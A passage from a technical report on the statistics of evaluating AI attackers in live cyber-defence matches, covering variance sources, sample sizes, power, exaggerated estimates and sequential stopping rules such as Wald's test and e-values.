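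Better measurements exist for software defenders. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* ran one trained defender, KEEP, several times from each of 100 starting conditions. The defender's random choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variance in its scores, with an interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. When chance has this much effect, repeated runs are valuable, but only for a claim about that particular defender. When the researchers retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, the copies' average scores ranged from −190 to −317. Running the original copy more often would not have revealed this spread. Both the attacker and the defenders were software, and the scores measured damage, so none of these values can replace the invented components for live matches.

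An assessor can still choose a design without knowing the components. For a fixed number of matches, replacing reruns with new teams or networks never increases the variance, because no term in the formula gets larger. Choosing between teams and networks is harder. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* describes a maximin design, which plans for the largest variance and correlation within a plausible range. For a yes/no outcome, the components add up to at most 0.25, so they can't all be large, but the assessor can compare designs under several ways of dividing that total.

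The table does this for three designs with 24 matches each. It lists the components in the order teams, networks, interaction, luck, and the entries are standard errors.

| Assumed components | 12 teams, 2 networks | 6 teams, 4 networks | 6 teams, 2 networks, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical trial: 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.16 | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.173 |
| Teams differ most: 0.10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.12 | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.168 |
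| Networks differ most: 0.01, 0.10, 0.02, 0.12 | 0.238 | 0.180 | 0.242 |
| Mostly luck: 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.22 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.129 |

The design with six teams on four networks has the smallest worst-case standard error, 0.18 compared with 0.24 for the other two designs. Using twelve teams on two networks is better only if teams differ much more than networks do. If the assessor can't obtain more than two networks, limiting the claim to those two removes the largest source of error in the third row and reduces the standard error for twelve teams from 0.24 to 0.08.

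## Sample sizes for claims about AI intrusion capability

The number of matches a trial needs depends on what the assessor wants to claim. One success proves that an AI attacker can break into a defended network, but showing that it almost never does can take hundreds of matches.

The table lists five kinds of claim, with an example of each and the number of independent matches it takes:

| Claim about attacker A | Example | Matches |
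|---|---|---|
| It can succeed | at least one success, if the true rate is 10% | 16 |
| It succeeds more often than a threshold | above 50%, if the true rate is 80% | 18 |
| It succeeds less often than a threshold | below 10%, if no match ends in success | 29 |
| It beats attacker B | true rates of 50% and 20% | 36 per attacker |
| It is no better than B by a stated margin | less than 20 points better, if both win 50% | 78 per attacker |

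Power is the probability that a planned trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Planners usually aim for 80% power and limit the chance of supporting a false claim to 5%. A claim that an attacker's success rate is above 50% can be wrong in only one direction, so the whole 5% applies to that direction. A test of whether two attackers differ allows 2.5% in each direction, because either could be better.

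### Showing that an attacker can succeed

One valid success shows that attacker A can break in, even if it loses every other match. The referee has to confirm that A itself reached the goal, under the conditions stated in the claim. For example, the Astra models' successes on Zero Energy show only that they can break in from the access they started with, not from outside the network.

Sample size matters here only because the attacker needs enough chances to succeed. If the attacker's true success rate is $p$, the probability of at least one success in $n$ matches is $1-(1-p)^n$. This probability reaches 80% after 3 matches at a true rate of 50%, 16 at 10%, and 32 at 5%.

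### Showing that a rate is above a threshold

To show that A wins more than half of its matches, the assessor sets a pass mark that A would be unlikely to reach if its true win rate were 50%. For 18 matches, the pass mark is 13 wins, which A would reach 4.8% of the time at that rate. If A's true win rate is 80%, it reaches the pass mark 87% of the time.

One match fewer makes a large difference. With 17 matches, 12 wins would be too common at a true rate of 50%, so the pass mark stays at 13 and power falls to 76%. The required number also rises quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold:

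| A's true rate | Matches | Wins needed to show a rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 7 |
| 80% | 18 | 13 |
| 70% | 37 | 24 |
| 60% | about 160 | about 90 |

AI tests sometimes fall far short of such numbers. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, tests for a preference that people show 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. Detecting it takes about fifty trials, but the first version of the test has six. With six trials, only a perfect score would be statistically significant, and an agent that shows the preference as often as people do would get one 10% of the time.

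### Showing that a rate is below a threshold

If A's true success rate is $p$, it loses all $n$ matches with probability $(1-p)^n$. The assessor can rule out a rate of $p$ or higher once that probability is 5% or less. This takes 29 matches without a success for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. In the earlier cost example, a team that plays one match costs \$8,168, so these trials would cost about \$237,000, \$482,000 and \$2.4 million.

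Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ for small $p$, the upper limit after $n$ failures is roughly $3/n$. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications, and gave it for more than 30 patients. For ten matches the rule gives 30% and the exact one-sided limit is 26%. (The 31% limit for ten matches in the earlier table of intervals allowed only 2.5% for this error.)

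A plan that allows no successes can easily fail even when the claim is true. If A's true rate is 2%, below the 10% threshold, A still wins at least one of 29 matches 44% of the time, and the trial then can't support the claim. The assessor can instead plan 46 matches and allow one success, or 61 matches and allow two. Both plans still rule out a true rate of 10%, and an attacker with a true rate of 2% passes the first 77% of the time and the second 88% of the time.

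The upper limit is a poor estimate of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three in comparisons may mix methods and get incoherent results. For example, if attacker A loses all ten matches and attacker B wins one of ten, someone who compares A's upper limit (26%) with B's observed rate (10%) would rank A as the greater risk, although A won fewer matches. The paper also notes that multiplying several such limits together makes the result even more pessimistic.

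A Bayesian estimate avoids mixing methods, but it depends on the prior. Two common "noninformative" priors give different average success rates after 29 losses: 3.2% with a uniform prior and 1.7% with the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for priors that use the available information. They say noninformative priors can lead to conflicting recommendations, and deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. For a claim that an AI system is safe to release, the assessor should also report the exact limit, since developers and critics are unlikely to agree on a prior.

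### Comparing two attackers

The test for a difference between A and B requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be about $1.96+0.84=2.8$ standard errors. If each attacker plays $n$ separate matches, solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

Distinguishing true rates of 50% and 20% takes $7.85\times0.41/0.09$, or about 36 matches per attacker. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs about 45. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so small differences take many more matches to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives a figure of about 356 trials per system for distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70%.

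Miller extends the formula to two models that answer the same questions, which here become defender teams. If each attacker plays $K$ matches against each team, the number of teams is

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from luck, and $\omega^2$ is the variance between teams in the true difference between A and B. On one network of the hypothetical trial, $\omega^2$ is $2\times0.02$ and each luck variance is 0.16. Detecting a difference of 30 percentage points takes 32 teams that each meet both attackers once, or 18 teams that meet each attacker twice. Without pairing, it takes 39 teams for each attacker, or 78 in all.

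The same formula gives the smallest difference that a planned trial can reliably detect. For six teams that each meet A and B once, that difference is 69 points, or about 86 after allowing for the $t$ multiplier. Such a trial can do little more than distinguish an attacker that nearly always wins from one that nearly always loses.

Evaluators face the same problem with automated tests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of AI coding agents and the models that drive them. It found that with three runs of each combination, the weaker of two came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Detecting the largest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculated that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. Each run in that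 study covers a whole set of tasks, so it averages out far more chance variation than one live match does.

Comparing an AI system with human attackers requires a sample of people as well as a sample of matches. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten people. If the ten were a random sample of professionals, the exact 95% interval for the share that ARTEMIS would outperform is 55% to nearly 100%, which is enough to conclude that its score beat those of most such professionals on that network. But the interval treats the agent's score as fixed, so it doesn't show how ARTEMIS would rank if everyone repeated the test.

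### Showing that one attacker is no better than another

To show that a new model is no more dangerous than the one already on sale, a developer has to name a margin and show that the upper confidence limit on the difference between the two models lies below it. A nonsignificant difference isn't enough, because a trial with very few matches would nearly always give that result.

If both attackers really have the same success rate $p$, the number of matches for each is

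$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\times2p(1-p)}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the margin and 1.645 replaces 1.96 because only one direction matters. At a success rate of 50%, a margin of 20 points takes 78 matches per attacker and a margin of 10 points takes about 310. If the new model is in fact 5 points better, the 20-point margin takes about 137. A wide margin keeps the trial affordable, but a model could win 20 points more often than its predecessor without failing the test, and few people would describe that as "no more dangerous".

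### Dependent matches and the ceiling on power

These sample sizes are all for independent matches. When several matches share the same pairing of team and network, the assessor can multiply the required number of matches by the design effect. With three matches per pairing and a correlation of 0.36 between them, the design effect is $1+2\times0.36=1.72$, so the 18 matches needed to claim a rate above 50% become about 31. This requires eleven pairings, each with its own team and network.

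The design effect is a less reliable guide for claims based on no successes. Suppose A always beats one pairing in ten and never beats the others. Its average success rate is 10%, but A would lose all 29 matches against one randomly chosen pairing 90% of the time. Repeating a match adds nothing in this case, so the assessor needs 29 separate pairings, or 87 matches at three per pairing.

If the number of teams is fixed, adding matches may never give a study enough statistical power. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) studied power in experiments that sample both people and stimuli, such as faces, in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*. As the number of people grows, power usually levels off below 100%, at a maximum that depends on the sample of stimuli. This happens because averaging over more people removes the variation between people, but the same few faces might still be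 unusual.

In a live trial, the few teams are like the faces. Suppose A's true average against teams like these on one network is 70%, with a variance of 0.06 between teams and 0.15 from luck. The assessor averages each team's results and tests whether the overall rate is above 50%. If the averages roughly follow a bell curve, the approximate power is:

| Teams | 4 matches per team | 10 matches per team | Unlimited matches |
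|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 46% | 53% |
| 12 | 67% | 77% | 84% |
| 24 | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Twelve teams playing four matches each give more statistical power than six teams playing any number of matches. The number of networks limits power more tightly. If the claim also covers similar networks but the trial uses only two, power can't exceed about 20%, even with unlimited teams.

Judd and colleagues note that many researchers expect extra participants to make up for a small set of stimuli. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. When participants and stimuli vary about equally, they advise enlarging the smaller sample. If each response burdens participants, they suggest giving different groups different stimuli. In live matches, six teams could play on two networks while six others play on another two, with no extra work for any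 team.

An assessor can also raise power by recruiting teams of similar skill, but the claim then covers only teams of that kind.

### Planning by simulation

Formulas don't cover uneven schedules, teams that drop out or unusual tests. A simulation can handle all of these. The assessor invents a world in which the truth is known, runs the planned trial in it thousands of times and counts how often the analysis finds the truth. For a comparison of A and B, the steps are:

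1. Write down the schedule (for example, 12 teams that each meet both attackers once on each of two networks) and the assumed strengths in log-odds, such as $\alpha_A=0.85$ and $\alpha_B=-0.85$. These give success rates of 70% and 30% against an average team. Choose an effect $w_k$ for each network, such as 0.3 and −0.3.
2. Draw a strength $d_j$ for each team from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Draw an interaction $g_{ij}$ for each attacker and team with standard deviation 0.5.
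3. For each match, compute $x=\alpha_i-d_j+w_k+g_{ij}$ and the success probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each match, and record a success if it is less than $p$.
5. Run the planned analysis on these results, such as a randomisation test on each team's wins for A minus its wins for B. Save the $p$-value and the estimated difference.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten thousand times. The share of $p$-values below 5% is the power.
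7. Set $\alpha_A=\alpha_B$ and repeat the simulation. The share below 5% is now the false-positive rate. If it is well above 5%, the analysis is wrong for this design.

With ten thousand repetitions, the simulated power has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points when the true power is 80%.

Step 2 has to be inside the loop, because a program that draws the teams once and reuses them calculates power for a claim about only those teams. The assumed strengths also need to be chosen carefully, because averaging over teams pulls success rates towards 50%. In this example, A wins 70% of its matches against an average team but only about 67% across all teams.

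Testing the program on a simple case with a known answer can expose coding errors. For example, one attacker could play 18 matches, with no differences between teams or networks, and need at least 13 wins to pass. The program should show the attacker passing 87% of the time if its true win rate is 80%, and 4.8% of the time if it is 50%.

The assessor should then repeat the simulation with larger differences between teams, a practice effect and one or two missing teams. The assumed gap between the attackers matters most. Gelman and Carlin warned in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) that researchers often take such an assumed effect from a small earlier study or from the smallest effect they would care about, and that either can be larger than the true effect. They recommended using outside evidence instead.

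### Exaggerated estimates

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. Suppose A's true success rate is 70% and the assessor tests whether it is above 50% with ten matches. Eight wins would not be significant, so A needs at least nine. A wins that many in 15% of trials, and its average success rate in those trials is 92%. Anyone who hears only about the significant trials would think that A exceeds the threshold by 42 points, when the true margin is 20. With 37 matches and 80% power, the average significant estimate is about 73%.

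Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average statistically significant estimate divided by the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below about 50%. Below about 10% power, significant results also often point in the wrong direction.

For the paired comparison of A and B by six teams on one network, the standard error is 24.5 percentage points. An estimate must therefore reach 48 points to be significant with a multiplier of 1.96, or 63 points with the correct $t$ multiplier. If A is really 20 points better than B, the 48-point threshold gives a power of 13% and an exaggeration ratio of 3.

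Large samples can also produce estimates that are exaggerated or have the wrong sign when the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin reanalysed a survey of 2,972 people which reported that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

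Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, called the idea of a sign error conceptually incoherent and preferred to teach researchers the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. Gelman replied on the same page that the calculations were meant to show what goes wrong when people select results by significance, and he advised researchers to always do a simulation study before collecting data.

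In the six-team trial, no estimate below 48 points can be significant, so any significant result will overstate a true difference of 20 points. The exaggeration ratio gives the average size of that overstatement. The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* computes it from a simulation with one line of code, which averages the absolute estimates from the significant repetitions and divides by the true effect. The overstatement comes from selecting significant results, so an assessor who reports every trial with its interval, significant or not, largely avoids it.

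### What past studies and exercises achieved

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) is the best evidence that a controlled trial can recruit professional attackers in large numbers. The researchers believed it was the largest study of its kind. It tested decoys, which are fake machines that waste an intruder's time. Each attacker worked alone on an identical copy of a network of 50 real machines. The four groups differed in whether the network also had 50 decoys and whether the researchers told the attackers that it might contain deception.

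*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 139 participants over 17 sessions. After exclusions, the analysis covered 123 people in groups of 28 to 35. Thirteen attackers (about 21%) stole valuable files from networks without decoys, compared with six (about 10%) from networks with decoys (reported $p = 0.055$).

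Even this study was too small to detect a difference of that size. By the formula for two attackers, detecting 21% against 10% takes roughly 170 people in each group, nearly three times as many as the study had. Sixty in each group would be enough for a gap such as 50% against 25%. Other measures did show significant differences. Attackers on networks without decoys, for example, reported an average of 6.5 successful exploits, compared with 1.4 on networks with decoys. But the researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out non-significant results for lack of space, so readers can't tell how many of the significant results to expect by chance.

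The organisers put everyone in a session into the same group when they could, which may also have made the results look more certain than they were. About eight people per session entered the analysis, so a correlation of just 0.05 between people in the same session would give a design effect of about 1.36. Participants worked alone in separate cubicles, which should have kept the correlation low.

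Ferguson-Walter and colleagues gave up some realism to get these numbers. The participants usually worked in groups of two or three for a week or two, but in the study they worked alone for one day per network and faced no human defenders. The study shows that a trial can include over a hundred human attackers, which would help in comparing them with AI systems, but it provides no evidence about attacks on a network with human defenders.

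Some exercises have enough defender teams. At the UK's Defence Cyber Marvel in February 2026, up to 40 teams defended separate networks in parallel for five days. Garside, in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, an account from the company that supplied the monitoring software, gives the total as more than 2,500 people from 29 countries. The table shows what such exercises could support if one AI attacker played each team once and the results were independent:

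| Exercise | Defender teams | Power to show a rate above 50%, if the true rate is 80% | Upper limit if the attacker never wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical trial | 6 | 26% | 39% |
| American student final, 2026 | 10 | 38% | 26% |
| Locked Shields, 2026 | 16 | 80% | 17% |
| Defence Cyber Marvel, 2026 | 40 | over 99% | 7% |

Forty teams would also be enough for a paired comparison of two attackers whose true success rates differ by 30 percentage points, but ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 teams.

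Organisers would have to change the rules before using these exercises as trials. The attackers at Defence Cyber Marvel were human teams. Garside reports that Elastic switched off its software's automatic blocking and its detection of malicious code in memory, because it would otherwise have caught most of the attackers' tools. The defending teams regained full use of the software only towards the end, after the attackers had a strong foothold. They also all relied on the same monitoring system, so one weakness in it could have affected 40 results at once. An AI attacker's success rate under those rules would probably overstate its success against teams that can use all their normal defences.

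## Stopping rules for trials run one match at a time

An assessor who runs matches one at a time sees each result before paying for the next match. If an attacker wins the first eight of 18 planned matches, the assessor may see little reason to pay for the other ten. Stopping early can reduce the average number of matches by a third or more, but the stopping rule has to account for how often the assessor checks the results.

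### Repeated looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the assessor runs it once. Each further look at the growing data gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that two looks raise the false-positive rate to 8%, five to 14%, ten to 19% and fifty to 32%. With enough looks, a significant result is certain even if there is no effect. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives 19% for five looks, but in Pocock's table that figure belongs to ten.)

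The false positive rate rises more slowly for yes/no results, because very few of the possible counts early in a series are significant. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated tossing a fair coin and testing for significance after every toss, and found false positives in about 6% of series of 10 tosses, 17% of series of 50 and 26% of series of 150.

The 18-match plan for showing that attacker A wins more than half its matches has a false-positive rate of 4.8% if the assessor tests once, at the end. If the assessor runs the exact test after every match and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to 9.9%. Winning the first five matches would be enough to end the trial, and an attacker with a true win rate of 50% does that 3% of the time.

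### Wald's test

Sequential testing began during the Second World War. A US Navy captain wanted a rule for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early, according to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020). The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in 1943, and the government kept it secret for a time because it saved so much testing. Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

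The test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether A's success rate is 20% or 50%. After each match, the assessor calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at 50% than at 20%, and takes the logarithm. A success adds $\ln(0.5/0.2)=0.916$ to this score, and a failure adds $\ln(0.5/0.8)=-0.470$. Let $\alpha$ be the accepted chance of concluding 50% when the truth is 20%, and $\beta$ the chance of the opposite error. The trial continues while the score stays between

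$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\beta=20\%$, the trial stops when the score reaches −1.56 or 2.77. Four straight successes give a score of 3.67, which ends the trial in favour of a 50% success rate. Three give 2.749, just short of the upper boundary. Four straight failures give −1.88, which ends the trial in favour of a 20% success rate. When results are mixed, about two failures cancel one success.

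Because $e^{2.77}$ is 16, every series of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least 16 times as probable if the true rate is 50% as it is if the true rate is 20%. About 80% of trials end there if the true rate is 50%, so at most about 5%, a sixteenth of 80%, can end there if the true rate is 20%.

The expected number of matches is approximately the average final score divided by the average change in score per match. At a true rate of 50%, the average final score is about $0.8\times2.77-0.2\times1.56=1.91$ and the score rises by an average of 0.223 per match, which gives 8.5 matches. The same calculation for a true rate of 20% gives 7.0. These approximations assume that the score stops exactly on a boundary, but each match moves it so far that it usually overshoots. Counting every possible series gives averages of 11.5 matches at 50% and 9.0 at 20%. The overshoot also makes the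 test stricter than planned, with actual error rates of about 3% and 15%.

A fixed plan with similar error rates needs 17 matches, and at least seven wins are required to conclude that the rate is 50%. Wald's test therefore saves about a third of the matches if A is strong and almost half if A is weak. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer matches on average under either hypothesis. *Sequential analysis*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the saving as roughly half when both error rates are 3% or less.

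The proof doesn't cover true rates that fall between the two hypothesized ones. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that doctors seldom adopted Wald's test because it might never end if the true value lay in that range. The test does end eventually if matches are independent, but the number of matches can't be known in advance. If A's true rate is 35%, a trial takes about 14 matches on average, and 29% of trials run longer than the fixed plan's 17. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* explains that the 2-SPRT, a variant of Wald's test, shortens trials in this middle range.

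A simpler remedy is to cap Wald's test at 17 matches. If the score is still between the boundaries at that point, the assessor concludes that A's win rate is 50% only if A has won at least seven matches. The false-positive rate is then 4.1% and the power is 79%, slightly below the 80% target. The average length falls to 8.2 matches if A's true win rate is 20%, 11.1 if it is 35% and 10.2 if it is 50%.

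### A few planned looks

Group-sequential designs check the results a few times, after planned blocks of matches, and use a stricter significance level at each look. Pocock's version uses the same level every time: 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten. In his example, a lymphoma trial, the final p-value for the difference between two drug combinations was between 1.58% and 5%. The difference would have been significant in a trial with one analysis, but Pocock called it inconclusive after five.

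The stricter level makes the longest possible trial longer. In Pocock's calculations for 90% power, the maximum and average sizes compare with a fixed plan as follows:

| Looks | Maximum size | Average size if the planned difference is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% larger | 22% smaller |
| 5 | 21% larger | 31% smaller |
| 20 | 33% larger | 33% smaller |

The first extra look provides most of the saving, and Pocock saw little advantage in more than five.

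O'Brien and Fleming proposed stopping boundaries that are very strict at first and relax later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares them with Pocock's rule, which stops a trial when the estimate divided by its standard error passes a constant. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold for this ratio is proportional to one over the square root of the number of results so far. The kidney treatment trial in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three looks at the data, with significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The two extra looks raised the required number of patients only from 546 to 560.

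With a dozen or so matches, the assessor should choose whole-number boundaries and calculate the error rate exactly. In the 18-match plan, the assessor could look once, after nine matches, and stop if A has won all nine. This raises the false-positive rate only from 4.81% to 4.86%, so the final pass mark can stay at 13 wins. Stopping after eight wins in nine would raise the rate too far, to 5.7%. An attacker with a true win rate of 80% wins its first nine matches only 13% of the time, so the nine-win rule rarely shortens the trial.

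Richard Simon's two-stage design, a standard plan for early trials of cancer drugs, stops early only when results are poor. For win rates of 20% and 50%, the version that minimizes the expected number of matches against a weak attacker starts with eight. If A wins two or fewer, the trial ends. Otherwise A plays ten more, and the assessor concludes that the rate is above 20% if A has won at least seven of the 18. An attacker with a true rate of 20% plays ten matches on average, and one with a true rate of 50% plays 16.6. The design suits an assessor who wants to drop weak attackers after a few matches and study strong ones at length.

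Other two-stage plans run the second stage only if the first gives an unclear result. RAC, a US Defense Department centre for reliability testing, gives an example of a plan that tests 20 devices and adds another 20 only if 14 or 15 of the first batch survive. The plan uses an average of 20.8 devices if 90% of devices would survive and 27.4 if 75% would.

### Stopping at any time

All these designs fix the interim looks or the stopping boundaries in advance. If a sponsor unexpectedly pays for five more matches, a group-sequential test no longer has a guaranteed error rate. With e-values, the assessor can stop, continue or extend the trial for any reason and keep that guarantee.

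An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It can be thought of as the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose the hypothesis is that A's success rate is 20%. A gambler starts with \$1 and stakes all the money on each match. A success multiplies the money by 2.5 and a failure by 0.625. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is $0.2\times2.5+0.8\times0.625=1$, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches \$20 is at most 1 in 20, however many matches are played. An assessor can therefore reject the 20% rate at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches \$20.

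This test uses the same multipliers as Wald's test, without the logarithms, but has no lower boundary. Four straight successes turn \$1 into \$39. With a cap of 20 matches, the test has 80% power if the attacker's true success rate is 50%, and it stops after 12.2 matches on average. Against a weak attacker, it almost always runs to the cap unless the assessor gives up earlier, which does not invalidate the test.

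| Plan for 20% against 50% | Most matches | Average at 20% | Average at 50% | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 17 | 17 | 17 | 3.8% | 83% |
| Fixed, but stopped once the outcome is certain | 17 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 3.8% | 83% |
| Simon's two-stage | 18 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 3.9% | 80% |
| Wald's test | no limit | 9.0 | 11.5 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Wald's test with a cap | 17 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 4.1% | 79% |
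| E-value with a cap | 20 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 2.9% | 80% |

Under the rule in the second row, the assessor can cancel the remaining matches after seven wins or eleven losses, because they can't change the conclusion. Stopping then leaves the test's error rates unchanged.

A confidence sequence does for intervals what an e-value does for tests. It gives an interval after every match, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. One way to build it is to run a separate bet against every possible rate $p$ and keep the rates that no bet has rejected. If the gambler spreads the money evenly over all alternatives from 0 to 1, the interval after $s$ successes and $f$ failures contains every $p$ for which

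$$\frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}<20\,p^s(1-p)^f.$$

For six wins in twelve matches, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 15% to 85%, compared with 21% to 79% for the exact interval from a fixed trial. The confidence sequence would need about 22 matches to become as narrow as the exact interval is after twelve. Those ten or so extra matches are a lot for an assessor who knows how many matches the budget allows, but reasonable if the end date is really unknown.

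### Comparing robots on few trials

Robotics has a similar problem, because someone has to reset the scene by hand after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing the success rates of two robot control programs. The user sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the allowed 5% false-positive risk evenly over them. Before any data arrive, it calculates which pairs of success counts should end the comparison after each trial, including as many of these pairs as the risk allows.

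In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel, succeeding in 56% of 50 trials with a briefly trained program and 92% with a version trained for longer. With a maximum of 50 trials of each program, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 of each. In a spill-cleaning task, a single program succeeded in 80% of trials in familiar conditions and 28% in unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed eight trials in each condition.

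These savings are large compared with the 50 trials the researchers ran, but a fixed plan with 80% power would need only about 15 trials of each program for the first gap and 8 for the second. STEP's main advantage is that the researchers didn't have to guess the gap beforehand. When they raised the maximum from 50 trials to 500, STEP reached a decision in the spill task after 13 trials, only five more than before.

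The saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential methods. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials of each program, compared with 578 for an older method and 554 for an anytime-valid test based on the same idea as e-values. The anytime-valid test was just as fast when the gap was wide but much slower when it was narrow. In two comparisons on real hardware with gaps of 8 and 9 points, no method reached a decision after 100 trials of each program, and Snyder and colleagues estimated that a maximum of 500 would be necessary. Sequential testing can detect large differences with fewer trials, but small differences still require too many for live matches.

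### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An assessor who wants an estimate can stop when the interval around it is narrow enough. Hariri and colleagues suggest adding runs until a Bayesian interval reaches a preset width. Optstop, the AISI software that Pilditch presented in August 2026, automates this for language-model tests. By default it stops testing a model on a task when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when further results barely narrow the interval.

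Pilditch ran nine tests to completion, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, and recorded when optstop would have stopped. It would have cut 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Ten attempts per question is a lot, however, and Pilditch notes that there is less to cut when fewer are planned.

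The default precision is unrealistic for live matches, since an evenly matched attacker would need about 1,900 independent matches to reach it. But a looser target can end the trial too early. Suppose the assessor uses a uniform prior and stops when the 95% interval is less than 40 points wide. The trial lasts about 21 matches if the attacker wins half of them, but only seven if it loses them all. An attacker with a true success rate of 20% has a 21% chance of losing its first seven matches, which would end the trial without a single success. When estimated performance is below 1%, Optstop guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

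Pilditch justifies the method partly by the stopping rule principle, which holds that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and the data but not on why data collection ended. This is correct for an assessor who accepts the prior, but it doesn't limit false positives. Suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior, checks after every match, and stops when the probability that A's rate exceeds 50% passes 95%. If the true rate is exactly 50%, 16% of trials will stop this way within 18 matches. A narrow interval can also be inaccurate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with nominal coverage of 94% contained the true value about 80% of the time. A safety claim that sceptics have to accept needs a stopping rule with a guaranteed error rate.

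### Teams that play more than once

Wald's test, STEP and the simple e-value described above assume that matches are independent. Suppose A always beats one team in five and never beats the others, so its average success rate is 20%. If its first four matches are against one randomly chosen team, there is a 20% chance that A wins all four, which leads Wald's test to wrongly conclude that the rate is 50%. If the four matches were against different teams, this error would occur in about one trial in 600.

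The assessor can avoid the problem by updating the score only once per team. To compare attackers A and B, each new team plays both in random order, and its result counts only if it loses to exactly one of them (a split), as in McNemar's test. The assessor can then test whether A wins 50% or 80% of the splits. Each split in A's favour adds 0.470 to the score, and each one in B's favour subtracts 0.916. With the same boundaries as before, the trial ends in A's favour if the first six splits all go to A, or against A if the first two go to B. With only six teams, the trial can again end in A's favour only if every team splits that way, so early stopping could save matches only when A was doing badly.

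### Teams booked in advance

Defender teams usually have to reserve match days weeks in advance. Wojton and colleagues describe the same obstacle in military testing, where planners fix the number of test runs and the resources for them early. They cite a military handbook's advice to budget for the longest possible trial rather than the expected one.

At the earlier price of \$8,168 for a team that plays one match, booking 17 teams costs about \$139,000. If A's true rate is 50%, the capped version of Wald's test uses 10.2 teams on average, which would cost \$83,000 if cancellation were free. If each cancelled team still costs half price, the average rises to \$111,000, which halves the saving. Booking teams in two or three blocks, with a planned look at the results between blocks, is often more practical than deciding after every match.

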